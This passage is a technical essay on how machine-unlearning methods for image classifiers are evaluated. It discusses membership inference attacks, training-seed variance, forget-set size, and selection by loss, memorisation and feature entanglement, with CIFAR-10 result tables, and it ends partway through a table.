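Suppose a network labels a strange-looking dog correctly with 95% confidence, so $o$ is about 2.9. Suppose also that $o$ averages 1 across networks that never saw this picture and 3 across networks that unlearned it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The formula then gives a probability of about 87% that the network trained on the picture. For an ordinary dog, networks that never saw the picture might also average 3, and the same 95% confidence would not help distinguish the two groups. A simple attack would treat both pictures the same way because the network's confidence is the same.

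*WARP* (2025) calls U-LiRA an adaptive attack because its shadow models use the same unlearning method and settings as the network under attack. Few real attackers would know these settings or could train so many networks. Hayes and colleagues accept that the attack may be unrealistic, but argue that a privacy test should match the strongest attacker as closely as possible.

*Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) notes that if a method meets the formal definition of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning, even the best attack of this kind can't be right more often than $\frac{1}{2}e^{\varepsilon} + \delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the limit is 55.3%. An attack that is reliably right 60% of the time would therefore show that the method doesn't achieve those values, but an attack that stays under 55.3% wouldn't show that it does.

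### What the stronger attack found

Among other things, Hayes and colleagues found that U-LiRA has higher overall accuracy. Their forget sets were random samples of 200 dog images, so strictly these results are for partial-class forgetting, although the held-out-data argument also applies there.

They estimated how detectable each of the 5,000 dog pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set was before and after unlearning. Most methods made a large proportion of the pictures harder to detect, but every method made some easier to detect. The average attack score doesn't show these increases, which would matter to anyone whose picture became easier to detect because they asked for its deletion.

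Unlearning also affected images that no one had asked to remove. After NegGrad+, nearly 70% of the dog images in the retained set were easier to identify as training images than before. SCRUB and ℓ1-sparsity had this effect on more than half of them. This is probably because these methods train further on the retained set, which strengthens the network's memorization of it. Testing only the forget set would not reveal this effect.

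Chance had a surprisingly large effect on the attack's results for individual images. For one image, the researchers trained 100 networks that differed only in the order in which they processed the data, and applied unlearning to each. The attack's estimated probability that the image had been in the training set averaged more than 90%, but it was below 60% for 20 of the networks, and for ten of those the attack gave the wrong answer.

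Hayes and colleagues think that much of the difficulty is in knowing when to stop. Networks forget different images at different speeds, and if unlearning continues for too long, an image's loss becomes suspiciously high. Most methods stop when the average loss over the forget set looks right, which may be too early for some images and too late for others.

U-LiRA can also be inaccurate because it assumes that a normal curve fits each group, and unlearning can produce lopsided distributions. For one CIFAR-10 image, the standard version was right 50.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, while a version that made no assumption about the curve's shape was right 55.6%.

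Cadet and colleagues ran U-LiRA on random forget sets from all classes of CIFAR-10. They trained networks on 64 different samples of the data and unlearned ten random forget sets from each, giving 640 unlearned networks per method. Of the methods that had done best against the simple attack, MSG and CT also did well against U-LiRA. CT transposes the weight grids in the network's convolutional layers and then trains the network on the retained set.

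Resisting the attack is not enough to show that a method imitates retraining. On CIFAR-100, MSG reduced the simple attack to chance level and removed the accuracy gap between the forget set and new images, but its accuracy on both was 38%, compared with 55% for a retrained model. CT also removed the gap, and its accuracy of 53% on both was much closer to the retrained model's.

### Variation between draws and training runs

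The result of a random-subset experiment depends on which forget set is drawn, on randomness in training the original model, and usually on random steps in the unlearning method. A single run may therefore not be typical.

Fan and colleagues' most striking result was for SCRUB, whose error on the forget set averaged 12.42% over ten trials of forgetting a random 10% of CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 19.82 points. Retraining averaged 5.28%, with a standard deviation of 0.33. SCRUB's test accuracy varied almost as much as its forget-set error, with a standard deviation of 17.94 points, so the whole network probably collapsed in at least one trial.

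A single collapsed run could produce these figures. Nine trials with an error of 6.2% and one with an error of 69% have the same mean and standard deviation. In that case, SCRUB would normally be within a percentage point of the retrained model but occasionally fail disastrously, and no run would have an error near the average of 12.42%. Reporting every trial, or at least the median and the worst one, would show whether this happened.

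Repeating the unlearning step alone doesn't solve the problem, as Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices. If a tester trains $I$ original models with different seeds and runs the unlearning method $J$ times on each, the variance of the average result is

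$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2}{J}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{train}}^2$ is the variance due to training and $\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2$ is the variance due to unlearning. Running unlearning more times reduces only the second term, whereas training more models reduces both.

Lanyon and colleagues estimated the variance due to the training seed and the variance due to the unlearning seed, using 75 training seeds with ten unlearning seeds for each. For UNSIR's forget accuracy after removing a whole class, these variances averaged 38.6 and 22.9, respectively. The mean of ten unlearning runs on one original model would therefore have a standard error of 6.4 points. Using ten original models with one unlearning run each would reduce it to 2.5 points.

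Repeated runs on the same original model can be especially misleading for methods without any random steps. A corrected version of SSD gives the same result every time, so it looks perfectly stable, but across original models the variance of its forget accuracy averaged 455, a standard deviation of about 21 points.

These experiments removed whole classes and subclasses, so the figures may not apply to random forget sets. Training was also not always the larger source of variation. When random-label unlearning removed a subclass, the unlearning seed accounted for most of the variance in forget accuracy. The formula holds for any forget set, and a tester who also draws a new forget set for each original model averages out the effect of any single draw. In their main comparison, Cadet and colleagues used ten training seeds but only one random forget set per dataset.

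### The size of the forget set

The held-out-data argument implies that the target should hardly change with the size of the forget set, as long as the retained set is large enough to train a good network. Fan and colleagues' results support this, since the retrained model's forget accuracy was 94.15% with 1% of the training set removed and 94.24% with 20% removed. The larger forget set mainly made the measurement more precise.

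An unlearning method's performance can depend on the size of the forget set. Li and colleagues removed 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of CIFAR-10 (1,000 to 10,000 images). Test accuracy was stable for most methods but varied considerably for SSD, Fisher forgetting and Amnesiac, which subtracts stored training updates. L-CODEC, which selects a subset of weights to change for each deleted image, lost much of its accuracy on both the test and forget sets as the forget set grew. PGU's forget accuracy stayed closest to the retrained model's.

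Even the smallest of these sets is large for a deletion request. A request to remove 20 photographs covers only 0.04% of a training set the size of CIFAR-10's. With 20 images, each one changes forget accuracy by five percentage points, and the standard error of a forget accuracy of 93% is 5.7 points, so forget accuracy shows very little about whether the request succeeded. Hayes and colleagues also warn that some methods work significantly worse on small forget sets. A good result from forgetting 10% of the training set is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle a request of realistic size. Cadet and colleagues acknowledge that a real service might have to process many small requests over time, while their benchmark tests a single large one.

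### When a request comes from a person or an institution

Cadet and colleagues consider random draws to be representative of the deletion requests that users of an image classification service would make. This is reasonable if each user has contributed one picture and the users who want deletion are typical of all users. It is less convincing if each user has contributed many pictures, because photographs of the same person resemble one another.

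Suppose a person has 20 photographs in a training set. A random draw of 10% would remove two on average and leave 18, so the retrained model could still learn the person's face. A real deletion request would cover all 20. The retrained model's accuracy on the deleted photographs should then match its accuracy on other people who weren't in its training set. Test accuracy is a fair target only if the test set contains no one from the training set.

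Similar photographs also make the measurement less precise. If each person contributes $k$ photographs, and the correlation between the network's successes on two photographs of the same person is $\rho$, the variance of forget accuracy increases by a factor of

$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

For 1,000 photographs of 50 people, 20 of each, and $\rho = 0.3$, the factor is 6.7. At 93% accuracy, the standard error rises from 0.8 to 2.1 points, about the same as for 150 photographs of different people.

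The face benchmarks MUFAC and MUCAC, like the 2023 NeurIPS competition, resemble real deletion requests more closely because they select people to forget rather than individual photographs. *ViT-MUL* (2024) describes the forget set in MUFAC as a group of individuals whose pictures have various labels from eight age groups. This forget set is spread across classes, like a random subset, but its images are related.

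An institution's request could differ even more from a random draw. If a hospital withdraws its scans from a shared training set, they may all come from the same type of scanner and from similar patients. If other hospitals contributed similar scans, a retrained model should lose little accuracy on the withdrawn ones, and the request will resemble random-subset forgetting. If the hospital was the only source of a type of scan, the retrained model may do much worse on those scans, as it does with an unusual subclass. Someone handling the request could estimate the right target accuracy using scans from a similar hospital that never contributed to the training set.

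## Forgetting the lowest-loss or highest-loss images, and two meanings of "hard to forget"

A random draw mixes ordinary images with odd ones, so its results average over both. Selecting images by loss separates them. The tester runs the original model once over the training set and ranks the images by loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Low-loss selection takes the images with the smallest loss, and high-loss selection takes those with the largest. In MUBox, each set has 1,000 images. Selection ignores class, so some classes may lose many more images than others.

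The rule requires only one pass through the data and no unlearning. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) points out that several other signs of difficulty in image classifiers, such as the number of unlearning steps an image needs, appear only after the unlearning has run.

### Why MUBox calls one set the worst case and the other the best case

Li and colleagues call low-loss selection "worst-case forgetting". They reason that low-loss images are highly representative of their classes, so a network can classify them correctly without having trained on them. They expect most unlearning methods, especially gradient-based ones, to struggle with these images. They call high-loss selection "best-case forgetting" because high-loss images probably contribute little to training and so should be easier to unlearn.

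The expectation about gradients has a simple basis. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct label's score is $p - 1$. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9999, the slope has a size of 0.0001. At a probability of 0.6, its size is 0.4, which is 4,000 times as large. Gradient ascent therefore starts very slowly on images that the network classifies confidently. It also has further to go. When only two classes compete, the correct label's score exceeds the other by

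$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is about 9.2 for the confident image and 0.4 for the doubtful one. The network starts to misclassify an image once this difference falls below zero.

The argument for "best case" is weaker. The same slope helps determine how far an image moves the weights in ordinary training, so a high-loss image influences each step more than a low-loss one. Li and colleagues may mean that high-loss images do little for accuracy on other images, but in their results this is equally true of low-loss images. The retrained model's test accuracy was 92.82% without the low-loss images, 92.93% without a random set and 92.75% without the high-loss images.

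### Two meanings, two opposite answers

Researchers use "hard to forget" in two senses:

- In the *recognition* sense, a forget set is hard if networks still classify its images correctly after unlearning.
- In the *retraining* sense, a forget set is hard if the original model is far from the retrained one, which leaves an unlearning method with a lot to change.

The table applies both to MUBox's CIFAR-10 results. The two medians cover the 17 approximate methods that handle all three forget sets and start from the main original model. The last column does not account for whether a method ended up above or below the retrained model.

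| Forget set | Original model, forget accuracy (%) | Retrained model, forget accuracy (%) | Do-nothing gap (points) | Median forget accuracy after unlearning (%) | Median distance from retrained model (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 lowest-loss images | 100.00 | 93.10 | 6.9 | 99.4 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 random images | 100.00 | 90.10 | 9.9 | 98.7 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 highest-loss images | 100.00 | 67.30 | 32.7 | 88.0 | 23.2 |

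The low-loss set is the hardest of the three to forget in the recognition sense, because the median method leaves a network that still classifies 99.4% of it correctly. The high-loss set is the hardest in the retraining sense. Its do-nothing gap is almost five times that of the low-loss set, and the median method ends up more than three times as far from the retrained model as it does with the low-loss set.

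Fan and colleagues use the recognition sense when they treat lower error on the forget set as a sign of greater difficulty. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) also use it in *LoReUn*, where they count an image as forgotten if the network misclassifies it after unlearning. They call the 10% of images with the highest loss the "easy" set and the 10% with the lowest loss the "hard" set. Zhao and colleagues use the retraining sense. They rank images by memorisation score, which measures how much more likely a network is to classify an image correctly if it trained on that image. They find that highly memorised images are harder to unlearn for most methods.

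The two senses are easy to confuse, even within one paper. For the low-loss set, Li and colleagues say SSD and MSG best balance forgetting and usefulness, because they reduced forget accuracy to 66.20% and 78.10%. The retrained model scores 93.10%, so both methods end up much further from it than the original model, which scores 100%. For the high-loss set, Li and colleagues instead judge methods by the gap to retraining, and conclude that most methods fail in what they call the best case. Zhao and colleagues argue throughout that memorised images make unlearning harder, but in one caption they describe the falling forget accuracy on these images as a sign that "unlearning becomes more effective".

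"Hard to forget" can have other meanings too. *Instance-Level Difficulty* (2024) also ranks individual images by how long they take to unlearn and how much their removal affects test accuracy. An image could be slow to unlearn without its removal harming the rest of the network, or quick to unlearn but harmful to remove.

### The case for the recognition sense

Some owners want a network to stop recognising particular images, for example to remove a bias, even if a network retrained without those images would still recognise them. Li, Shen and colleagues focus largely on harmful pictures from image generators, which can be harmful whether or not the generator memorised them. For such purposes, the images that a network continues to recognise need the most attention, and an owner can find them without retraining.

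However, the evidence that low-loss images resist unlearning is less informative than it looks. Li, Shen and colleagues recorded the original model's loss on each forget-set image, applied several unlearning methods, and found that the images the network then got wrong had higher original losses on average than those it still got right. But if an image's correct label leads by only 0.4, a much smaller disturbance will flip the prediction than if it leads by 9.2. A method that damaged the network at random would probably flip the high-loss images first too, without removing anything specific to them.

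Li, Shen and colleagues use their finding to adjust existing methods. During unlearning, each forget-set image receives a weight of

$$w = e^{-\ell/\tau}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on that image and $\tau$ is a setting that controls how quickly the weight falls as the loss rises. With $\tau = 1$, the weight equals the probability that the network gives to the correct label. One version calculates the weights once, from the original model. The other updates them as unlearning proceeds, so it pushes less on images whose loss has already risen.

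Their results fit the idea that the recognition sense suits some scenarios better than others. In whole-class forgetting on CIFAR-10, a retrained network misclassifies every removed image, so making all the images unrecognisable is the right goal. The version with updated weights raised the tug-of-war score, for which 100 is ideal, from 98.53 to 99.35 for random labels and from 99.13 to 99.75 for SalUn. When the forget set was a random 10% of the training images, a retrained network still recognised 94.51% of them. The same adjustment then slightly lowered the score, from 96.88 to 96.77 for random labels and from 96.70 to 96.61 for SalUn. It raised the score from 98.97 to 99.34 for a method that combines gradient ascent with training on the retained set and changes only selected weights. The changes for random forget sets are small enough that they could be due to chance.

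The main objection to the recognition sense is that even retraining fails by this standard. Fan and colleagues, who use optimisation to search for difficult forget sets, found sets that the retrained model classified without error, and they describe these as the worst case for unlearning. But the retrained model never trained on those images, so there was nothing left to remove. An unlearning method could make the network misclassify them only by making it behave differently from a correctly retrained one.

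Saying that a network "recognises" an image also overstates what a correct label reveals. Labelling a photograph of a dog as "dog" does not identify the photograph, the dog or its owner. In a face recogniser with one class per person, the label does identify someone, but asking the network to stop giving that label is a request for whole-class forgetting, which retraining would also achieve.

### The case for the retraining sense

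The retraining sense of "hard to forget" follows from the definition of unlearning, because a method that does nothing succeeds if the original model already behaves like one retrained without the forget set. A model that classifies an image correctly has therefore not necessarily memorised it.

The distinction is clearest with mislabelled images. If someone has labelled a picture of a cat as "dog", a network will usually predict "dog" only if it has memorised the mistake. The picture tends to have a relatively high loss even after training, because the correctly labelled cats train the network to predict "cat" for similar pictures. Correct unlearning changes the prediction back to "cat", whereas unlearning a typical picture of a cat changes almost nothing.

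Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, convert the distance from retraining into a measure of time. They assign each image a "privacy loss", an upper limit on how much training on that image can change the distribution of possible networks. This is different from the loss used in training. They estimate it from the size of the image's gradient at 35 points during a single training run, so images that have a strong effect on the weights get high values.

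Their theory covers fine-tuning with added random noise, for one deleted image at a time. The distance to the retrained distribution shrinks exponentially, apart from a remainder that further steps do not remove. Ignoring the remainder, if the distance starts at $G_0$ and falls at rate $c$, the number of steps needed to bring it down to $\delta$ is

$$k = \frac{1}{c}\ln\frac{G_0}{\delta}$$

A larger starting distance therefore takes longer to close, but the time grows only with the logarithm of that distance. Suppose, as an illustration, that the accuracy gaps in MUBox shrank in the same way, at the same rate for both sets. The high-loss set would then need about six times as many steps as the low-loss set to get within five points of the retrained model, because $\ln(32.7/5)$ is 1.88 and $\ln(6.9/5)$ is 0.32.

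Sepahvand and colleagues tested the prediction on whole forget sets, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. They sorted the training images by privacy loss and took five sets of 1,000 from evenly spaced points in the list. For each set, they fine-tuned the original model on the retained images and counted the epochs, or passes through the data, until its score came within 5% of the retrained model's. Sets with a higher average privacy loss took longer, whether the score was the error on the forget set or the result of a membership inference attack. The trend also held for fine-tuning without added noise and for ℓ1-sparsity. Each result is an average over ten runs, which makes this much stronger evidence than a single comparison.

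They also compared the networks' weights. Along a straight line from one network's weights to another's, the loss usually rises and then falls, forming a hump, even after equivalent neurons are matched up. The hump between the original and retrained models was higher for forget sets with a higher privacy loss. After fine-tuning, it was about as high as the hump between two separately retrained models. Images that take longer to unlearn therefore also leave the original model further from the retrained one by this measure.

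Sepahvand and colleagues found that the size of an image's gradient at the end of training correlated strongly with its privacy loss. Images with a high final training loss generally have large gradients. Although the researchers did not select images by final loss, their result therefore indirectly supports the view that high-loss images take longer to unlearn, at least by fine-tuning.

### A large gap can be easy to close

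The do-nothing gap measures how much there is to unlearn, which is not quite the same as how hard it is to unlearn. Forgetting a whole class starts with a 100-point gap, yet several methods close it completely, and BiasShift does so by changing only one number.

The MUBox results also depend on how difficulty is defined. On the low-loss and random sets, the median distance from the retrained model after unlearning was the same as the do-nothing gap, so many methods had made no progress. On the high-loss set, the median distance was 29% smaller than the do-nothing gap. High-loss images were therefore easier for these methods than low-loss ones if difficulty means the proportion of the gap that remains, but harder if it means the number of points that remain. Sepahvand and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by measuring the time needed to reach a fixed target, but their measure applies only to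 methods that eventually reach it.

Training on a set of images may affect the network's confidence even when the accuracy gap is small. In MUBox, the attack based on confidence labelled none of the low-loss images as unseen when applied to the original model, but 12.1% when applied to the retrained one. So training on these images did affect the network, even though it would have classified most of them correctly anyway. The gap was 18.6 points for the random set and 37.0 points for the high-loss set, so the three sets rank the same way as they do for accuracy. The attack based on modified entropy was an exception, with its largest gap, 48.1 points, on the low-loss set.

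The attack based on ordinary entropy is particularly misleading for high-loss images. It labelled 100% of them as unseen by the original model, which had trained on all of them, but only 60.4% as unseen by the retrained model, which never saw them. Anyone who takes a higher score to mean better forgetting would conclude that the original model had forgotten the images more thoroughly than the retrained one.

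This is probably because entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probabilities across the labels, regardless of which label is correct. The original model puts nearly all the probability on one label for most of its training images, so an image looks unfamiliar if its probabilities are even slightly more spread out. The retrained model can put nearly all the probability on a wrong label, which makes the image look familiar.

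The retraining sense is the better guide for requests to delete personal data, because it focuses on images that have changed the network. The recognition sense is more useful when an owner wants to change what the network can do. If a benchmark reports only which set is "harder", readers can't tell which sense it measured.

### The low-loss result is weak

The high-loss set differs from the random one by 22.8 points, which is far more than sampling error could explain. The difference at the other end is only three points. For two sets of 1,000 images with accuracies of 93.1% and 90.1%, the standard error of the difference is

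$$\sqrt{\frac{0.931 \times 0.069}{1000} + \frac{0.901 \times 0.099}{1000}} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2 points. The observed difference is about two and a half times as large, which would be moderate evidence if the random set were typical. It was probably not, because the retrained model's accuracy on it was well below its test accuracy.

Test images make a better comparison. The model retrained without the low-loss images classified 93.10% of them correctly, compared with 92.82% of the test set. By this measure, the images that are supposed to be the most representative in the training set were only 0.3 points easier than new images, a difference well within sampling error.

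Other ways of choosing easy images have a much larger effect. When Zhao and colleagues removed the 3,000 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest memorisation scores, their retrained network classified 99.7% of them correctly, although its test accuracy was only about 84%. Low-loss selection in MUBox seems to have been poor at finding images like these, which a network can classify without training on them.

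The likely reason is that the network had fitted its training data too closely for the final loss to be informative. The original model's accuracy on the 50,000 training images was 100% after rounding, so most of the losses were probably close to zero. A probability of 0.9999 gives a loss of about 0.0001, and a probability of 0.99999 gives a loss of about 0.00001. Sorting by loss ranks these two images differently, but the difference may depend on little more than the order in which the images arrived near the end of training. A memorised image can also reach a loss close to zero.

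The history of training contains more information. Suppose a network trains for 30 epochs and ends up giving the labels of two images a probability of 0.999 each. If it was already confident about one image after two epochs but learned the other only in the last five, their average probabilities over the run will be very different. *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (2024) describes several substitutes for memorisation scores that use such averages, and *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses similar ones based on confidence, entropy and accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that average confidence had a rank correlation of −0.80 with memorisation on CIFAR-10, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

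This problem affects high-loss selection less because the highest losses are more spread out. Both selections still depend on one original model. A model trained with a different seed would rank the images differently, especially those with the lowest losses, and the only way to measure how much the retrained model's accuracy would change is to repeat the training runs.

### When high loss does not mean memorised

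High-loss images have a large do-nothing gap only if the original model has learned to classify them correctly. MUBox reports a counterexample with SISA, which divides the training data among several smaller networks. SISA's original model classified only about 89% of the training images correctly, so it misclassified most of its highest-loss images despite having trained on them.

| Forget set | SISA before unlearning, forget accuracy (%) | SISA after exact unlearning, forget accuracy (%) | Do-nothing gap (points) |
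| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 lowest-loss images | 96.50 | 95.40 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 random images | 89.40 | 85.40 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 highest-loss images | 4.10 | 4.60 | −0.5 |

Here the random set has the largest gap. The network recognised nearly all the low-loss images with or without training on them, and it failed on nearly all the high-loss images either way. Training probably made the most difference to images between these extremes.

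A high loss can mean that the network memorised an image with difficulty or that it never learned the image at all. Only the first is possible if the network fits its whole training set. Networks trained on large and varied collections often do not, so high-loss selection may pick images with almost nothing to unlearn. The original model's accuracy on the forget set shows which case applies.

### An inconsistency in the high-loss results

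In MUBox, the score of the attack based on correct answers should equal 100 minus forget accuracy. The model retrained without the high-loss images has a forget accuracy of 67.30%, so its score should be 32.70. MUBox reports 61.80, which would imply a forget accuracy of 38.20%.

The results for the other methods suggest that Li and colleagues used 67.30% in their calculations. For 16 of the 17 approximate methods in the comparison above, adding the published gap to 67.30 gives a forget accuracy that matches the attack's score. For SalUn, a gap of +8.6 implies an accuracy of 75.9%, and the attack's score is 24.10, so the two add up to 100. But this shows only that Li and colleagues consistently measured gaps from 67.30%. If that figure was wrong, every gap would contain the same error and the match would be just as good.

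The comparison between forget sets holds in either case. With a retrained accuracy of 38.20%, the do-nothing gap for the high-loss set would be 61.8 points instead of 32.7, so the set would be even harder to forget in the retraining sense. The results for individual methods depend more on which retrained accuracy is used. SalUn would be 37.7 points above the retrained model instead of 8.6, and SSD would be 2.4 points above it instead of 26.7 below.

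## Memorised images and images close to the retained data

Zhao and colleagues choose forget sets by how strongly the network has memorised the images and how much the forget set overlaps with the retained set in the network's features, rather than by the final training loss.

### The memorisation score

The memorisation score, which Zhao and colleagues take from work by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, compares networks that trained on an image with networks that did not. For a training procedure $A$, a training set $D$ and an image $x_i$ with the label $y_i$,

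$$\operatorname{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus i)}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

The first term is the probability that a network trained on the full set gives the image its label. The second is the same probability for a network trained on everything except that image.

Suppose someone trains 100 networks on a full set of photographs and another 100 on the same set minus one ordinary picture of a cat. All of the first hundred label the picture "cat", and so do 99 of the second hundred, so the picture's memorisation score is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01. If another cat picture is mislabelled "dog", and all 100 networks trained on it label it "dog" but only four of the 100 trained without it do, its score is 0.96. A correctly labelled picture of a cat in an odd pose might score around 0.5.

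An image's memorisation score is the accuracy on that image of models trained with it, minus the accuracy of models trained without it, averaged over training runs. For a forget set of one image, this equals the average gap in forget accuracy between the original model and a model retrained without the image. Averaged over the whole training set, the first accuracy is the training accuracy and the second is roughly the test accuracy, so the mean score is about equal to the generalisation gap. Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of about 84%, which implies a mean score of about 0.16. Most images score much lower, and a minority with high scores raises the average. A random forget set therefore consists mainly of images that need almost no unlearning.

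The memorisation score can be misleading when several similar images are removed together. If a training set contains two nearly identical photographs of a strange-looking dog, each may have a low score, because a network trained without one can still learn to recognise it from the other. Removing both could still have a large effect. This matters when people who have contributed many similar photographs ask for them to be removed.

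### Cheaper substitutes for the score

Estimating the scores requires training a very large number of networks. By Zhao and colleagues' timings, this took roughly 950 times as long as retraining one network on CIFAR-10, so anyone with enough compute to estimate the scores would do better to retrain.

Their substitute is the network's average confidence in the correct label over the course of training. If $\theta_e$ stands for the weights after epoch $e$ of $E$, and $p_{y_i}$ for the probability of the correct label, then

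$$C_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_{y_i}(x_i; \theta_e)$$

Memorised images tend to have low average confidence during training, and the rank correlation between average confidence and memorisation score was stronger on CIFAR-100 (−0.91) than on CIFAR-10 (−0.80). The extra computation took 8% of the time needed for retraining on CIFAR-100 and 17% on CIFAR-10. Forget sets with low average confidence or high memorisation scores were also harder to unlearn. The correlations are strong enough to sort images into broad groups, but at −0.80 many individual images could still be misjudged. The model's owner has to record the confidences, or save the weights, while the original model is training.

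Final loss seems to be a much weaker substitute. A network retrained without the 3,000 most memorised CIFAR-10 images classified 23.4% of them correctly. In MUBox, a network retrained without the 1,000 images with the highest loss classified 67.3% of them correctly, or 38.2% if the reported attack score, which is inconsistent with the first figure, is the correct one. The smaller set should have been more extreme and so had the lower accuracy. Part of the difference may come from training, because MUBox's network was more accurate on new images and so had probably memorised less.

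### Forget sets with low, middle and high scores

Zhao and colleagues sorted the training images by memorisation score and made three forget sets of 3,000 images each: those with the lowest scores, those with scores nearest 0.5, and those with the highest. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, and compared methods by their tug-of-war score. If $a_u(X)$ and $a_r(X)$ are the unlearned and retrained models' accuracies on a set $X$, written as fractions, then

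$$\mathrm{ToW} = \prod_{X \in \{D_f,\, D_r,\, D_{\text{test}}\}} \bigl(1 - |a_u(X) - a_r(X)|\bigr)$$

For example, the original CIFAR-10 model has a forget accuracy of 100% on the high-memorisation set, compared with 23.4% for the retrained model. Both models have a retained accuracy of 100%, and their test accuracies differ by 1.4 points. The original model's score is therefore $(1 - 0.766) \times 1 \times (1 - 0.014)$, or 0.231.

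The table gives tug-of-war scores on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Low memorisation | Middle memorisation | High memorisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 |
| SCRUB | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.780 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 |
| Random labels | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 |

The retrained model still classified 99.7% of the low-memorisation set correctly, so the original model scored 0.988 unchanged, and no method did better. On the high-memorisation set, the original model scored only 0.231, and on CIFAR-100 it scored 0.026. Most methods did worse as memorisation rose. SalUn and random labels were exceptions on CIFAR-10, because they lower forget accuracy sharply even when a retrained model would still classify the images correctly. Zhao and colleagues use these differences in RUM, which splits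 a forget set by memorisation and unlearns the parts in turn.

Most methods end further from the retrained model on highly memorised sets, mainly because they start further away. On the middle set, SCRUB raised the score from 0.723 to 0.923, closing 72% of the distance to a perfect 1. On the high set, it closed 71%. Fine-tuning closed 58% on the middle set and 69% on the high set. By this measure, the most memorised images were no harder to unlearn than the middle group.

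The scores are also imperfect. Removing images with scores near 0.5 should produce a do-nothing gap of about 50 points. The gap was 47 points on CIFAR-100 but only 26 on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 scores probably overstated how much the network depended on training on those images.

Zhao and colleagues tuned each method's settings for the best tug-of-war score. Computing that score requires a retrained model, so the methods might do worse on a real deletion request, when no retrained model is available. Most results are averages of three runs. SCRUB's score of 0.780 on the high set has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.101, so its lead over fine-tuning there could be due to chance.

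The tug-of-war score uses only accuracy, so it can miss differences in confidence. Zhao and colleagues also calculated a version that replaces forget accuracy with the share of the forget set that a membership inference attack labels as unseen. In this version, the original model scored 0.340 on the middle set, down from 0.723. The order of the three sets stayed the same, with scores of 0.973 for the low set and 0.041 for the high set.

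### The entanglement score

The second property is how close the deleted images lie to retained images in the network's feature space. If they are close, a change that makes the network forget a deleted image may also affect its retained neighbours. Zhao and colleagues call this property entanglement and measure it in the model before unlearning begins.

Let $\phi_i$ be the features of image $i$. Let $\mu_f$, $\mu_r$ and $\mu$ be the average features of the forget set, the retained set and the full training set. The entanglement score is

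$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{\dfrac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i \in D_r}\lVert\phi_i - \mu_r\rVert^2 + \dfrac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{j \in D_f}\lVert\phi_j - \mu_f\rVert^2}{\dfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_r - \mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_f - \mu\rVert^2\right)}$$

The numerator measures how widely each set spreads around its own centre, and the denominator measures how far the two centres lie from the overall centre. The score is therefore high when both sets are widely spread and their centres almost coincide.

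The formula gives no direct way to pick images for a desired score, so Zhao and colleagues sorted the training images by distance from the overall centre. The 3,000 most distant images became the low-entanglement set. For the medium and high sets, they took blocks of 3,000 closer images from further down the list. The low, medium and high sets scored 309.94, 1076.99 and 1612.21 on CIFAR-10, and 963.82, 2831.24 and 3876.90 on CIFAR-100.

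It helps to work out what the formula gives for the standard scenarios. Consider first a whole class in an idealised network, where every image lies exactly at its class's centre and the classes are evenly spaced. The forget set has no spread, and its centre is as far from the overall centre as any image is. With ten classes, the score is about 2. A random draw is the opposite case. If $V$ is the average squared distance of an image from the overall centre, the centre of $m$ randomly drawn images misses the overall centre by a squared distance of only about $V/m$. The top of the fraction is then about $2V$ and the bottom about $V/2m$, so

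$$\mathrm{ES} \approx 4m$$

A random forget set of 3,000 images would have an entanglement score of about 12,000, so the "high" entanglement set, at 1,612, is much less entangled than a random one. The names "low", "medium" and "high" only rank the three sets relative to each other.

The score also depends on the size of the forget set. By the same calculation, a random draw of 300 images would score about 1,200, close to the medium set, although its images would be just as mixed with the retained ones as those in a larger random draw. Only scores for sets of equal size are therefore comparable. Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that averaging the features may not capture entanglement accurately. The formula does have this weakness. A forget set of isolated images on every side of the overall centre would still score high, because their positions would cancel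 out in the average.

### Separating entanglement from memorisation

Entanglement and memorisation are different properties. Zhao and colleagues calculated entanglement scores of 21,134 for their low-memorisation set on CIFAR-10, 32,786 for the middle set and 14,737 for the high set. All three are above the roughly 12,000 expected for a random draw. Heavily memorised images look unusual, but as a group they do not occupy a separate region of the network's feature space. Each entanglement set also contained images with memorisation scores across the whole range from 0 to 1.

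It is less clear whether the entanglement experiment measured only the effect of entanglement. The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with tug-of-war scores in the last six rows.

| | Low entanglement | Medium entanglement | High entanglement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean memorisation score | 0.084 | 0.134 | 0.390 |
| Retrained model, forget accuracy (%) | 95.1 | 94.1 | 77.3 |
| Original | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 |
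| Fine-tuning | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.800 |
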